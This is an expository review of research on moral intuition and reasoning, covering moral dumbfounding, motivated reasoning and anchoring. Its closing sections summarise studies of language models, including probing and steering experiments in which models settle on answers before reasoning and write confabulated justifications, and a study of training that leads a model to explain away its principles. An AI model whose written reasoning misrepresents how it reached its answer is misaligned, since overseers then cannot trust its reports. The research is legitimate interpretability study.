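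The second study first reproduced dumbfounding. Of 28 students, 21 condemned the act. The experimenter told 19 of these that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none of them changed their verdict. The condemning students went from giving about two reasons on average to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 agreed with the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. By Haidt's criteria, most of them were dumbfounded. But the researchers then asked whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences, and all 21 said no. The researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressure to do so, or had assumed that they had to answer as if harm were impossible.

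In the third study, 53 students gave a verdict on the story. Four weeks later, they said whether they believed its assurances, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. Only 14 believed that nobody was harmed and also thought such harmless acts were acceptable, so they had no apparent reason to condemn the siblings. Four of the 14 had condemned them anyway, and the researchers interviewed these four. One changed her verdict, one gave up the principle that harmless acts are acceptable, and one said he had only been reporting society's view. The fourth kept his verdict but could not justify it, so Royzman and colleagues put the rate of true dumbfounding at one in 53, or about 2%.

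The study can't show that dumbfounding is as rare as that figure suggests, because most of the 53 participants either had a reason to condemn the act or didn't condemn it, so they couldn't have counted as dumbfounded. Only three people disapproved without an apparent reason, and one of them was dumbfounded. Three people are too few to estimate how common dumbfounding is.

The larger difficulty is that the students in the third study gave their verdicts first and their beliefs about harm a month later. Royzman and colleagues concede that people may infer harm from wrongness, so that a student who finds the act repellent concludes that it must end badly. *The theory of dyadic morality* argues that people perceive harm intuitively, much as they perceive wrongness. A sincere belief in harm could therefore be part of the first intuition, or a rationalization of it. Readers in the first study answered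 questions about harm without being asked for a verdict, but they could still have silently condemned the siblings. So the experiments are good evidence that most people have reasons against the act, but they don't establish that those reasons produced the verdict.

The two sides also disagree about disgust. Haidt cites interviews in which people's feelings predicted their verdicts on offensive acts better than their beliefs about harm did. Royzman and colleagues found the opposite when they analysed both together. People who didn't believe the relationship would survive unharmed were more likely to condemn the act, and disgust added no significant predictive power.

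Some statements that Haidt treats as signs of dumbfounding may also be short versions of a principle. When Royzman and colleagues pressed students who had said only "it's immoral", the students replied that incest is inherently wrong and that this case was incest. That reason is coherent, but it is a poor check on a first verdict, because someone who consults only that principle will condemn every case of incest, whatever the other facts.

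Uhlmann and Zhu suggest that the interviewers may have been wrong to ask about the act rather than the person who did it. Their participants were more often dumbfounded by a harmless but offensive act than by a harmful one, but this happened less often when they had to justify a judgment of the person instead of the act. People who can't say why an act was wrong may still be able to say what it shows about the person's character.

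Later work by McHugh and colleagues, summarized in the *Moral Dumbfounding* notes, supports the phenomenon but complicates it. Only one of the four studies they published in 2017 clearly separated the dilemmas from each other, and the other three took place online. In 2023, they reported that the story most likely to cause dumbfounding varied by place. It tended to be incest in Western samples and was cannibalism in a Chinese sample. In samples from India and from the Middle East and North Africa, it was a dilemma about whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Participants who thought it wrong to push him couldn't answer the argument that it would save more lives, but they kept their verdict. Disbelief that a story is harmless can't explain the footbridge cases, since everyone agrees that somebody dies. Some participants may have doubted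 that one body would stop a trolley, or relied on a rule against killing that they couldn't defend.

### Reasoning that interrupts intuition or trains it

Even if dumbfounding is real, it concerns a few shocking cases. Fine (2006) makes a broader objection in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?* Fine uses research on stereotypes, which Haidt had offered as an example of automatic judgment.

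Fine first argues that reasoning can intervene between an intuition and a verdict. In one experiment, researchers brought certain personality traits to participants' minds and then asked them to form an impression of someone. Most participants saw those traits in the person. The exceptions were those whom the researchers had motivated to be accurate and who had no second task occupying their attention. Since automatic processes don't need attention, Fine concludes that deliberate thought corrected the impression. In another experiment, people who expected to work with an elderly woman for a shared cash prize described her in less stereotyped terms. They were also slower to switch off a light during her self-description, a sign that they were thinking harder about her.

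Fine's other main argument is that deliberate reasoning can become intuitive over time. Researchers asked people with little prejudice to rate racist jokes. Those who had reported that their gut reactions fell short of their principles rated the jokes more favourably when distracted. The rest, who had reported no such gap, disliked the jokes equally whether distracted or not. Fine suggests that this second group had once corrected their reactions deliberately and that the correction had since become automatic. A quick verdict of this kind would reflect earlier reasoning, just as an experienced doctor's first impression reflects years of explicit diagnosis. Since a rationalized verdict is as good as the intuition behind it, reasoning that only defends such an intuition would often be defending a correct verdict.

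She also finds a gap in Haidt's third argument. People who invent reasons for an intuitive verdict do so because they can't observe what caused it. If conscious reasoning caused the verdict, they can observe it, and their report may be accurate. The shock experiment can't show which case is typical of moral judgment.

Haidt's model is consistent with some of this. It includes links for private reasoning, and it predicts that a strong intuition will persist beneath a reasoned verdict, as the distracted raters' response to the jokes suggests. The dispute is mostly about how often such reasoning happens. Fine notes that more than 90% of people report a gap between how they do respond to stereotyped groups and how they think they should, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people only defend their first reactions. But people can notice this gap without closing it. Much of her evidence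 concerns impressions of people rather than verdicts on acts, and she agrees that how often people make such corrections in everyday moral life is an open question.

### Verdicts before and after reflection

The direct way to measure how often private reflection overturns a verdict is to record people's first verdict, let them think, and ask again. Bago and De Neys did this in 2019 with dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save more, and told participants to give their first answer quickly. Quinlan and Cohen report the results using the field's labels, "utilitarian" for accepting the sacrifice and "deontological" for refusing it.

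| First answer | Second answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | about 74% |
| Refuse | Accept | about 11% |
| Refuse | Refuse | about 10% |
| Accept | Refuse | about 5% (the remainder) |

People therefore changed their verdict in about 16% of cases. About 87% of the cases that ended in acceptance had also started with it, so people seldom needed slow thinking to reach the answer that the traditional theory attributes to slow thinking. This fits Haidt's claim that people usually keep their first verdict.

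However, deliberation overturned about half of the initial refusals and only about 6% of the initial acceptances. People who defended every first verdict equally well would not produce this difference. Hurried mistakes would produce some of it, because when most people favour one answer, their mistakes make up a large share of the other answers. Nobody knows the correct answers to these dilemmas, so the figures can't show whether the changes were improvements.

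In Japan, reflection moved verdicts the other way. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 119 female students whether they should pull a lever that would divert a runaway train from five people to one. The students answered on a six-point scale within five seconds, again with no time limit, and again after about five minutes of discussion in groups of three or four. The number in favour of pulling the lever fell from 63 (52.9%) to 52 (43.7%) and then to 44 (37.0%). At least 11 students must have changed sides while thinking alone, and more may have, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in these totals.

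Hashimoto and colleagues think the students became less willing to take responsibility for a death, rather than more committed to a rule against killing. Scores for this unwillingness rose between the first answer and the last and predicted refusal at every stage, while scores for belief in the victim's rights and dignity did not do so consistently. If this is right, reflection changed verdicts without necessarily testing them. Thinking longer about blame can influence a person's verdict, but blame may have little to do with whether pulling the lever is right.

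The design leaves other explanations open. Between their first and second answers, the students filled in a questionnaire containing statements such as "I do not want to be responsible for victimizing one person", which could have suggested the consideration that changed their minds. No comparison group answered three times without the extra time or the discussion, so repetition alone may have had an effect. The net change was eight students after discussion and eleven after private thought, which counts slightly against a model in which other people do most of the persuading. But the discussion came last, when the students most open to change may already have changed their answers.

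Comparisons between groups add little evidence that reflection regularly changes moral verdicts. Quinlan and Cohen describe an experiment with more than 1,400 participants in which neither time pressure nor a distracting task changed how often people accepted the sacrifice. In *Can cognitive psychological research on reasoning enhance the discussion around moral judgments?*, Bialek and Terbeck (2016) cite a finding by Paxton and colleagues that people who do better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, make more utilitarian judgments. They also cite an objection from Baron and colleagues, who think the test picks out open-minded people who already held utilitarian views before the experiment. If so, the correlation does not show whether reflection changed anyone's verdict during it.

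All of these dilemmas are also hypothetical. Haidt expects reasoning to work best on problems that involve little emotion and no one the reasoner knows, so people may change their verdicts more often in trolley problems than in a quarrel about a friend. Hypothetical verdicts may also differ from what people do. In another experiment that Quinlan and Cohen discuss, participants could press a button to divert an electric shock from five mice to one. Among those who only read about the choice, 34% said they would not press it, while 16% of those who faced the cages did not press it.

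### What a change of verdict reveals about the process

Researchers often take a shift toward sacrifice as a sign that reasoning has defeated emotion. Quinlan and Cohen argue that nobody has earned that inference. Their target is Greene's dual-process theory, with its slow, calculating process and its fast, emotional one. To read the process from the answer, they say, a researcher has to assume three things:

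- People use only these two kinds of reasoning, and never guess or ask, for instance, what a virtuous person would do.
- Each kind always favours the same answer.
- Neither kind ever makes a mistake.

Suppose half the participants pull the lever. This is usually taken to mean that half reasoned about consequences and half followed a rule, though it could also mean that all of them guessed, or that all reasoned about consequences and made mistakes half the time. An experiment that uses the three assumptions to label its answers can't test those assumptions. The labels are also doubtful because when five professional philosophers examined a widely used set of dilemmas, they judged that fewer than half involved a choice between utilitarian and deontological options.

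Brain scans don't make the inference sound. In 2004, Greene and colleagues found more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex when people accepted a harmful act for the greater good, such as smothering a crying baby to save a hidden group from soldiers. Fine read this as deliberation challenging an intuition, since nobody had asked the participants to justify themselves. In 2007, Haidt accepted it as a case of people overriding their initial horror. Quinlan and Cohen object that the same region is active in working memory and many kinds of decisions, so its activity can't be used to identify moral reasoning. The 2004 study also linked an area associated with emotion to utilitarian answers.

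This critique weakens Fine's case more than the before-and-after experiments. The 16% figure still holds, because whether people changed their answer doesn't depend on how the two answers are labelled. But we can no longer assume that a change toward sacrifice came from reasoning. It could also have come from a second intuition, as in Haidt's sixth link, or from inconsistency.

People also don't seem to apply a single principle of saving the most lives. In a pilot study that Bialek and Terbeck describe, more than 60% of almost 200 participants would pull the lever, but only one participant would kill a patient whose organs could save five others, even though the gain in lives is the same. Many participants could no doubt have given reasons for treating the cases differently, but they clearly weren't basing their verdicts on a principle about numbers.

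### How much of the lawyer comparison survives

A better test of the comparison needs a first reaction that the experimenter knows to be baseless. Haidt and Thalia Wheatley used hypnosis to make participants feel a flash of disgust on reading an ordinary word, "take" for some and "often" for others. Participants condemned wrongdoing more harshly when the story contained their word. In one further story, which involved no wrongdoing, a student council president named Dan either "tries to take" or "often picks" discussion topics that will interest both professors and students.

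The psychologists expected participants who felt disgust to condemn Dan, look for a justification, find none and give up the verdict. Most did let him off. But a third of those who read the word they had been hypnotised to find disgusting said that he had done something wrong, compared with none of the others, and a few gave reasons, such as that Dan was "a popularity-seeking snob". Haidt rightly presents this as a striking case of invented reasons, but on his own interpretation most people also overrode a baseless reaction. If all of those who read the word felt disgust, deliberation confirmed the wrong verdict in about one in three of them, far below the near-total confirmation that would make it worthless. The rate would be higher if hypnosis failed on some of them, and probably also for a conviction that people had held for years rather than a passing feeling about a stranger.

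The evidence supports a weaker form of the lawyer comparison. First moral verdicts usually last, people often give reasons that didn't produce their verdicts, and some people keep a verdict without any reason at all. But in the same experiments a minority change their minds, more readily about some verdicts than others, which contradicts the strong form of the comparison, in which reasoning never overturns the first verdict.

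If the weaker version is right, a system that deliberates only when its confidence is low would deliberate on the cases where reasoning is most likely to change the verdict. Haidt expects reasoning to overturn an intuition mainly when the intuition is weak, and low confidence is a rough sign of a weak intuition.

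## Anchoring and motive: two ways a first verdict steers later reasoning

A first verdict can steer later reasoning because the reasoner wants it to be true, or simply because the reasoning starts there. Psychologists call the first case *motivated reasoning* and the second *anchoring*. Either can leave a wrong verdict uncorrected and backed by a page of arguments, but a remedy for one may do little about the other.

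In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning. Some people only want to be accurate, while others have a "directional goal", which means they want a particular answer. She argues that people with directional goals still can't believe whatever they like, because they also want to feel objective. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they can't. Their wish affects which memories and rules come to mind as they build the case. A student who hopes to do well at university may recall more past successes than failures, without noticing that he could also have remembered enough to support the opposite conclusion.

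Anchoring can happen even when people don't want a particular answer. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, though nobody wanted the wheel to be right. The original explanation was that people start from the number they have, adjust it and stop too soon. Reasoning might stop too close to a first moral verdict in a similar way, even though a verdict isn't a number. Someone who starts from "impermissible" may think of confidentiality first and stop before she considers the sister's health.

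### Changing the wish, then the first answer

An experimenter can separate anchoring from motive by changing one and holding the other fixed. Suppose the doctors on the ethics board each review the case of the patient's sister, starting from the same draft verdict of "impermissible". If the board decides that telling the sister is permissible, someone will have to make a phone call that everyone dreads. Half the doctors learn that they would have to make the call, and the other half learn that a colleague would. If the doctors who would have to call uphold the draft more often, their motive is affecting their reasoning.

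The experimenter then presents the call as a colleague's in every case and changes the draft to "permissible" for half the doctors. If their conclusions follow the draft, they are anchoring. This is the planted-verdict test for rationalization described earlier, with the reviewer's interests held constant. A doctor could show both effects, and comparing the sizes of the effects would indicate which one matters more.

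In this test, doctors can reasonably defer to a draft by a respected colleague because it is evidence, so the experimenter has to choose the draft at random and tell them so. People who produced the first verdict themselves may want to have been right, so changing that verdict would also change which answer they want to be true. A planted verdict avoids this problem but leaves out a motive that may be common when people review their own decisions.

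### Two studies of the death penalty

Psychologists who study motivated reasoning usually recruit people who already disagree and show them the same evidence, rather than using this test. In the best-known example, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) argues that people accept evidence for their side at face value and scrutinize evidence against it. Haidt uses such findings to support his lawyer comparison.

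Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the procedure. The psychologists selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from 151 Stanford undergraduates. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. For each study, students first saw only the result and reported how it had changed their attitude. They then read about the methods, critics' objections and the researchers' replies, rated the study and reported their change of attitude again. All the scales ran from −8 to 8.

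Supporters rated the study that found deterrence as better conducted than the other by 3.1 points. Opponents preferred the study that found no deterrence by 1.8 points. The reported changes of attitude show when the two groups diverged (positive numbers mean more support for the death penalty):

| After reading | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result only: deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Result only: no deterrence | −0.7 | −0.9 |
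| Full details: deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Full details: no deterrence | +0.7 | −0.8 |

Both groups moved toward the evidence when they had seen only a study's result. After they read the details and objections, each group reported moving further toward its own side, even when the study contradicted it. This resembles using deliberation to defend an earlier view. But as Kunda points out, the psychologists supplied the objections, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the students would have thought of them on their own.

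Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online in 2014 with 118 people and got very similar ratings of the two studies. They did not reproduce the finding that both camps moved in the same direction after reading only the results, because supporters reported moving slightly toward support even after the unfavourable study. Their main criticism is that the original experiment had no control condition and relied on people's own reports of how they had changed. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different combinations of studies, both supporters and opponents moved toward the side the evidence favoured. They add that no replication comparing attitudes measured before and after has found the two camps moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, describe real polarization as an infrequent outcome of reading mixed evidence. People do seem to rate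 evidence more highly when it supports their views, but reading mixed evidence seldom drives them further apart.

### How a prior belief can imitate a motive

Unequal ratings of favourable and unfavourable studies don't establish a motive, because people usually already believe what they want to be true. A supporter of the death penalty may want it to deter murder and also think, from what he has read, that it does. That belief alone could make the unfavourable study look worse to him.

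An invented example shows how. Suppose 60% of studies are sound and always report the truth, while the other 40% are flawed and report either result with equal probability. Ann is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and Ben is only 10% sure. Neither cares which is true. Both read a study that found no deterrence, and use Bayes' rule to ask whether it is sound:

P(sound | result) = P(sound) × P(result | sound) ÷ P(result)

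For Ann, a sound study would report no deterrence with probability 0.1, so the numerator is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The possibility that the study is flawed adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 to the probability of the result, for a total of 0.26, so Ann puts the chance that the study is sound at 23%. For Ben, the numerator is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the total is 0.74, so he puts the chance at 73%. They rate the same study very differently, although both reasoned correctly and neither had a preference.

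Ann's confidence in deterrence also drops from 90% to 69%, and a second, independent study with the same result would lower it to 36%. Enough evidence would therefore change her mind, whereas someone with a strong enough motive might keep finding faults with the studies. One study on each side would return Ann and Ben to where they started, so this example explains unequal ratings but not polarization. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even polarization is consistent with unbiased evaluation of evidence.

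Psychologists have tried to separate the effects of wishes from those of prior beliefs. Kunda describes an experiment in which people read that caffeine either worsened a serious disease or slowed it. People with a reason to reject the finding, such as heavy coffee drinkers who read that caffeine was harmful, listed fewer strengths in the study's methods. She accepts that heavy coffee drinkers may also have started with different beliefs about caffeine, but notes that the few researchers who tried to rule out prior beliefs got similar results. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, describe a more recent attempt by Celniker and Ditto, who asked people whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. The participants then judged the methods of an invented study, some without knowing its results. Wishes and beliefs both contributed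 to the bias. Hutmacher and colleagues caution that measuring the two separately may not fully separate their effects, because people may believe a policy works partly because they support it.

### Whether better reasoners are better advocates

If deliberation serves a motive, people who are good at it should be especially good at defending their side. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue that this happens on politically divisive questions. Their explanation is that one person's mistaken belief about gun control has almost no effect on policy, but disagreeing with friends and neighbours about it can damage those relationships. So people have reason to use their intelligence to agree with their group.

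Kahan and colleagues tested this on 1,111 American adults with a table of numbers that is easy to misread. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rash improved in 200 of 300 people who used a cream and in 80 of 100 who didn't. The rash improved in a smaller share of users (67%) than non-users (80%), but the cream may seem to work because 200 is more than 80 and more than the 100 users who got worse. Some participants saw a table like this about a skin cream, and others saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

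People with better numerical skills did much better on the skin-cream version. On the gun version, political disagreement about what the numbers showed was greatest among the most numerate. Their skill helped them find the right answer only when that answer suited their politics.

Later attempts to reproduce this result have mostly failed. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, cite one independent team, in Australia, that reproduced it, six that did not, and three that got mixed results. One of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 people. Defenders of the original finding questioned whether such attempts were fair tests. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post discusses whether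 an early failure by Ballarini and Sloman was a convincing replication, and Kahan and Peters argued that small, unrepresentative samples could hide the effect.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their experiment to meet that objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a national panel, which one of the original researchers had confirmed was representative enough, and tested them on five divisive topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numerical skill helped equally whether the answer was welcome or not. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half showed the larger political bias, though the difference between the halves was not statistically significant.

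The political bias remained at about 8 points after Stagnaro and colleagues allowed for people's prior beliefs about the topic, so something like a motive may have been at work, but skill didn't make the bias worse. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 adults and found motivated numeracy when they grouped people by prior attitude to the issue, but not by political identity. Stagnaro and colleagues found no such pattern for prior beliefs. The claim that skilled reasoners are generally better at defending their side now has weak support.

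### What extra thinking did to climate arguments

Comparing skilled and unskilled people can't show what deliberation does, because they also differ in what they know and believe. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) manipulated deliberation directly. Participants rated their agreement with three arguments for human-caused climate change and three against. Some had unlimited time. Others had 28 seconds per argument and had to remember a pattern of dots while they read. The researchers also recorded each person's party and existing beliefs about the climate, which overlap less than one might expect, since most Republicans in the sample believed in human-caused climate change.

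In two experiments, deliberation widened the gap between people who believed in human-caused climate change and people who denied it. It did not widen the gap between Democrats and Republicans with the same climate beliefs, which it should have done if people deliberate to defend their party. For arguments against climate change, deliberation lowered agreement by about 8 points among believers, and raised it among deniers by 13 points in one experiment and 10 in the other. It had no significant effect on ratings of arguments for climate change.

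These results don't support the theory that deliberation serves party loyalty, but they don't show that deliberation is an impartial check either. Bago and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish people who were defending their beliefs from people who were honestly using those beliefs to judge new claims, as Ann did. They prefer the honest explanation, partly because deliberation increased the influence of prior beliefs most for unfamiliar arguments. They reason that if people were defending their beliefs, the effect should be strongest for familiar arguments, where beliefs are likely to be firmer. But people may already have a reply to a familiar argument and need time to invent one only for an unfamiliar argument.

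On either explanation, deliberation made some people's judgments worse. With time to think, deniers rated bad arguments more favourably, while believers rated them less favourably. Their ratings moved away from those people gave in a hurry, so the belief that steered them wasn't their quick reaction to the argument. Deliberation can therefore change a fast verdict and still only bring it into line with an older mistake.

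### Whether a machine can have a motive

Kunda deliberately leaves open how the mind represents a motive. For a language model, a practical equivalent is a lasting tendency to favour certain conclusions. A tester can try to change that tendency through the model's instructions or training while keeping the first answer fixed. This version of the test doesn't depend on whether the model wants anything beyond having that tendency.

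Cues that motivate people don't seem to affect models in the same way. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four American experiments on political opinion, which had involved 8,558 people. In one experiment, the experimenters told some participants they would have to justify their party affiliation, which led them to agree more with their party about an energy law. To make others want to be accurate, the experimenters told them they would have to justify their opinion.

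If models responded to such cues as people do, their average opinions should have varied across conditions in a similar pattern. Pate and colleagues could compute 22 correlations between models and people, and only three were statistically significant. The highest was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law. Many comparisons were impossible because the models often gave no opinion, and only three models answered often enough to be compared on all four experiments.

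This is good evidence that these models, all now old or small, are poor substitutes for human participants, but weaker evidence that models have nothing like a motive. Asking a model to justify its party affiliation can't have much effect if it has none. The correlations also reflect how models respond to the policies and arguments themselves, so a low correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the motivational cue. In one of the experiments, Pate and colleagues gave models demographic identities, and the models still didn't behave like people. However, the researchers cite other work in which models with assigned identities did show human-like motivated reasoning.

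Training may come closer to creating a motive. Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that training a model toward behaviour that conflicts with written principles leads it to explain those principles away more in its reasoning.

### Anchoring that survives more reasoning

The evidence for anchoring in models is more direct, because testing for it requires only a number in the prompt. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether longer reasoning reduces anchoring and five other biases, using 30 short management scenarios (five per bias) and seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each scenario had a plain version and one with a biasing feature, such as an irrelevant number. Kraishan ran the reasoning models with different limits on reasoning length and collected ten answers per combination, for a total of 12,350 calls.

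Models answered by choosing from a numbered scale, and Kraishan calculated

bias score = *k* × (average answer with the biasing feature − average answer without it) ÷ (number of options − 1)

where *k* is +1 or −1, so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. A score of 0 means that the feature made no difference on average, and a score of 1 means that it moved the answer across the whole scale.

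Anchoring was the only bias that clearly went in the same direction as in humans, and it appeared in all seven models. The irrelevant number influenced answers without determining them, with an average score of 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on a scale of eleven options. The shift was very consistent, and its standardized effect size was very large (d = 1.89), meaning the average shift was nearly twice its typical variation across models, settings and scenarios.

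Across all six biases, reasoning models were no less biased than the versions that answered directly, and no model's bias reliably fell as it reasoned longer. The clearest comparisons come from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, because Kraishan could turn reasoning on and off in the same model.

A simple instruction may have reduced anchoring slightly more than longer reasoning did. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell in all five scenarios that tested it. The average reduction was 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and was just short of statistical significance (p = .057). Longer reasoning had no statistically reliable effect either, so the experiment doesn't establish that restating the numbers works better.

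With only five scenarios per bias, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from reasoning. Some models also reasoned much less than their limits allowed. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 produced more, roughly 1,300 to 1,600 tokens on average, but the limit often had no effect on the length. The results are weak evidence about the much longer reasoning of the strongest current models.

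The anchors were also numbers in the prompt, not verdicts the models had reached themselves. A model reviewing its own answer might be more or less likely to change it. Still, the experiment shows that a model can write hundreds of tokens of reasoning without discounting an irrelevant starting point, even when it has no apparent reason to favor that number.

### Why the cause matters for the remedy

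Incentives for accuracy address motive by giving people a reason to prefer the right answer to the convenient one. Hutmacher and colleagues report that rewards for accuracy and reminders to be accurate can reduce motivated reasoning to some degree. Incentives should do less about anchoring, since people who anchor may already be trying to be right. But Kunda describes experiments in which people anchored less on probability questions when they expected to justify their judgments or thought those judgments would affect someone's life. She suggests that wanting to be accurate helps when people know a better method and can use it, and she lists other biases that incentives failed to remove.

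In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, people judged guilt and character with less bias if they learned before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments. Learning this after reading the evidence, but before giving a judgment, made no difference. Triggered deliberation usually starts after the first reading, so a reminder then that the case is important may come too late to reduce bias.

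Hiding the first answer addresses anchoring by removing the starting point. People can't easily forget a verdict they have reached, but the designers of a hybrid system can leave the fast verdict out of the slow component's input. This is one of several ways to make a second look more independent. It won't remove a motive, since the doctor who dreads the phone call can reach "impermissible" without seeing a first answer. It also won't correct a mistaken prior belief or a blind spot that both components share.

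## Answers settled before the reasoning is written

Hiding the fast verdict from the slow component only helps if the slow component doesn't reach its own verdict as soon as it reads the case. A language model processes the whole question before it writes the first word of its reasoning, so it may already have an answer by then. If it does, step 1 of the argument against triggered deliberation holds even when nobody has shown the model a first verdict.

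A *pre-committed answer* is an answer fixed in the model's internal state before it writes its reasoning. *Performative reasoning* is reasoning that continues after the model is confident of its answer, without revealing that confidence. A model can reason performatively without a pre-committed answer, for instance if it works out the answer halfway through and keeps writing as if undecided.

### How researchers look for an early answer

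For every token it reads or writes, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a simple formula that predicts something from them. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model has settled on "permissible" or "impermissible" by the time it finishes reading about the doctor and the patient's sister. They run the model on hundreds of other cases, record the activations just before the reasoning starts, and note how each case ends. They then compute a direction:

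w = (average activations before "permissible") − (average activations before "impermissible")

The more closely the activations for the new case line up with w, the more strongly the probe predicts "permissible".

Researchers often score a probe by its AUC, the same measure as the AUROC that Bailo used for confidence. Here it measures how often the probe ranks a case ending in "permissible" above one ending in "impermissible", with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. An AUC of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean 90% of the predictions are right.

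*Forced answering* uses the written reasoning instead. Researchers cut it off partway, add a phrase such as "The answer is", and record the model's answer. Doing this at many points shows when the answer stops changing.

Both methods can show that an answer is available early, but not that it influences the final one. To test that, researchers *steer* the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations while it runs:

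new activations = old activations + α × w

A positive α pushes the model toward "permissible" and a negative α toward "impermissible". If w matters, pushing along it should change more answers than pushing equally far in an unrelated direction.

### Yes/no questions in small models

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used these methods on five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four kinds of yes/no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe used the activations at the final colon. The ranges below cover the five models.

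| Task | AUC before reasoning | Change in accuracy from reasoning (points) | Right answers that changed without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | −10.4 to +11.8 | 2% to 14% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99 to 1.00 | −1.4 to +2.6 | 0% to 2% |
| Sports | 0.81 to 0.96 | +7.4 to +11.2 | 10% to 52% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | −0.2 to +24.2 | 0% to 20% |

The AUC was above 0.9 for most combinations of model and task, but lower on logical deduction, where some models gained a lot from reasoning. Cox and colleagues infer that the models worked out those answers while writing.

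For the last column, they took 50 correct answers per model and task and replaced the reasoning with three dots. Most answers stayed the same, which they treat as direct evidence that the answer existed before the reasoning. But few answers changed even on logical deduction, where the probes did worst. A model may be able to work out an answer when asked for it, without having settled on it earlier.

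The early answers could still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an edited version that implied the opposite answer, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers on anachronisms and 10% to 38% on social acceptability.

Social acceptability is the closest of the four tasks to a moral verdict, and its results are the least encouraging. After reasoning, between 11% and 19% of the models' answers still disagreed with the dataset's labels, though some of the labels are debatable. Of the answers that matched the labels, at most one in 50 changed when the reasoning was removed, so reasoning had probably corrected very few mistakes.

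### Reasons written for a planted answer

Cox and colleagues then steered the models toward the wrong answer on questions they had answered correctly. This resembles the planted-verdict test for rationalization, but with the verdict planted in the activations instead of the prompt. Pushing along w changed more answers than pushing in an unrelated direction, especially in the two largest models. Unrelated pushes also changed up to about half the answers, as one would expect if they disrupted the models enough to make them guess.

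Some steered models invented a false premise and reasoned correctly from it. One, asked whether it was plausible that the footballer Lionel Messi shot a free throw, wrote that Messi is a basketball player and answered yes. Another, asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, equated it with whistleblowing and called it commendable. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, which here means inventing facts, not giving a false account of one's own motives.

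Other models stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. One wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then answered that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

The researchers had another language model classify the reasoning. In a random sample of 200 classified responses, 47 had false premises with a conclusion that followed, 40 had true premises with a conclusion that didn't, and 108 had both faults. The classifier judged the other five sound, apparently by mistake. The responses with both faults, over half of the sample, wouldn't persuade a careful reader, and such responses became more common as the push got stronger.

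The experiment also can't show that a belief formed before the reasoning caused these answers, because Cox and colleagues added w at every token after the prompt, including those in the final answer. The push could have changed the word "plausible" to "implausible" directly, which would explain the limes example. They acknowledge this and suggest that stopping the push before the answer phrase would be a better test.

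Steering also had little effect in the one reasoning model they tested, GPT-OSS 20B. Steering along w changed answers about as rarely as steering in an unrelated direction, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. They suggest that a reasoning model's answer may depend more on what it writes, because its training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found different results in two other small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied whether a model decides before it starts reasoning if it will call a tool, such as a weather service. Their probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 before the first reasoning token. The strongest steering changed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, the set of questions and the direction of steering.

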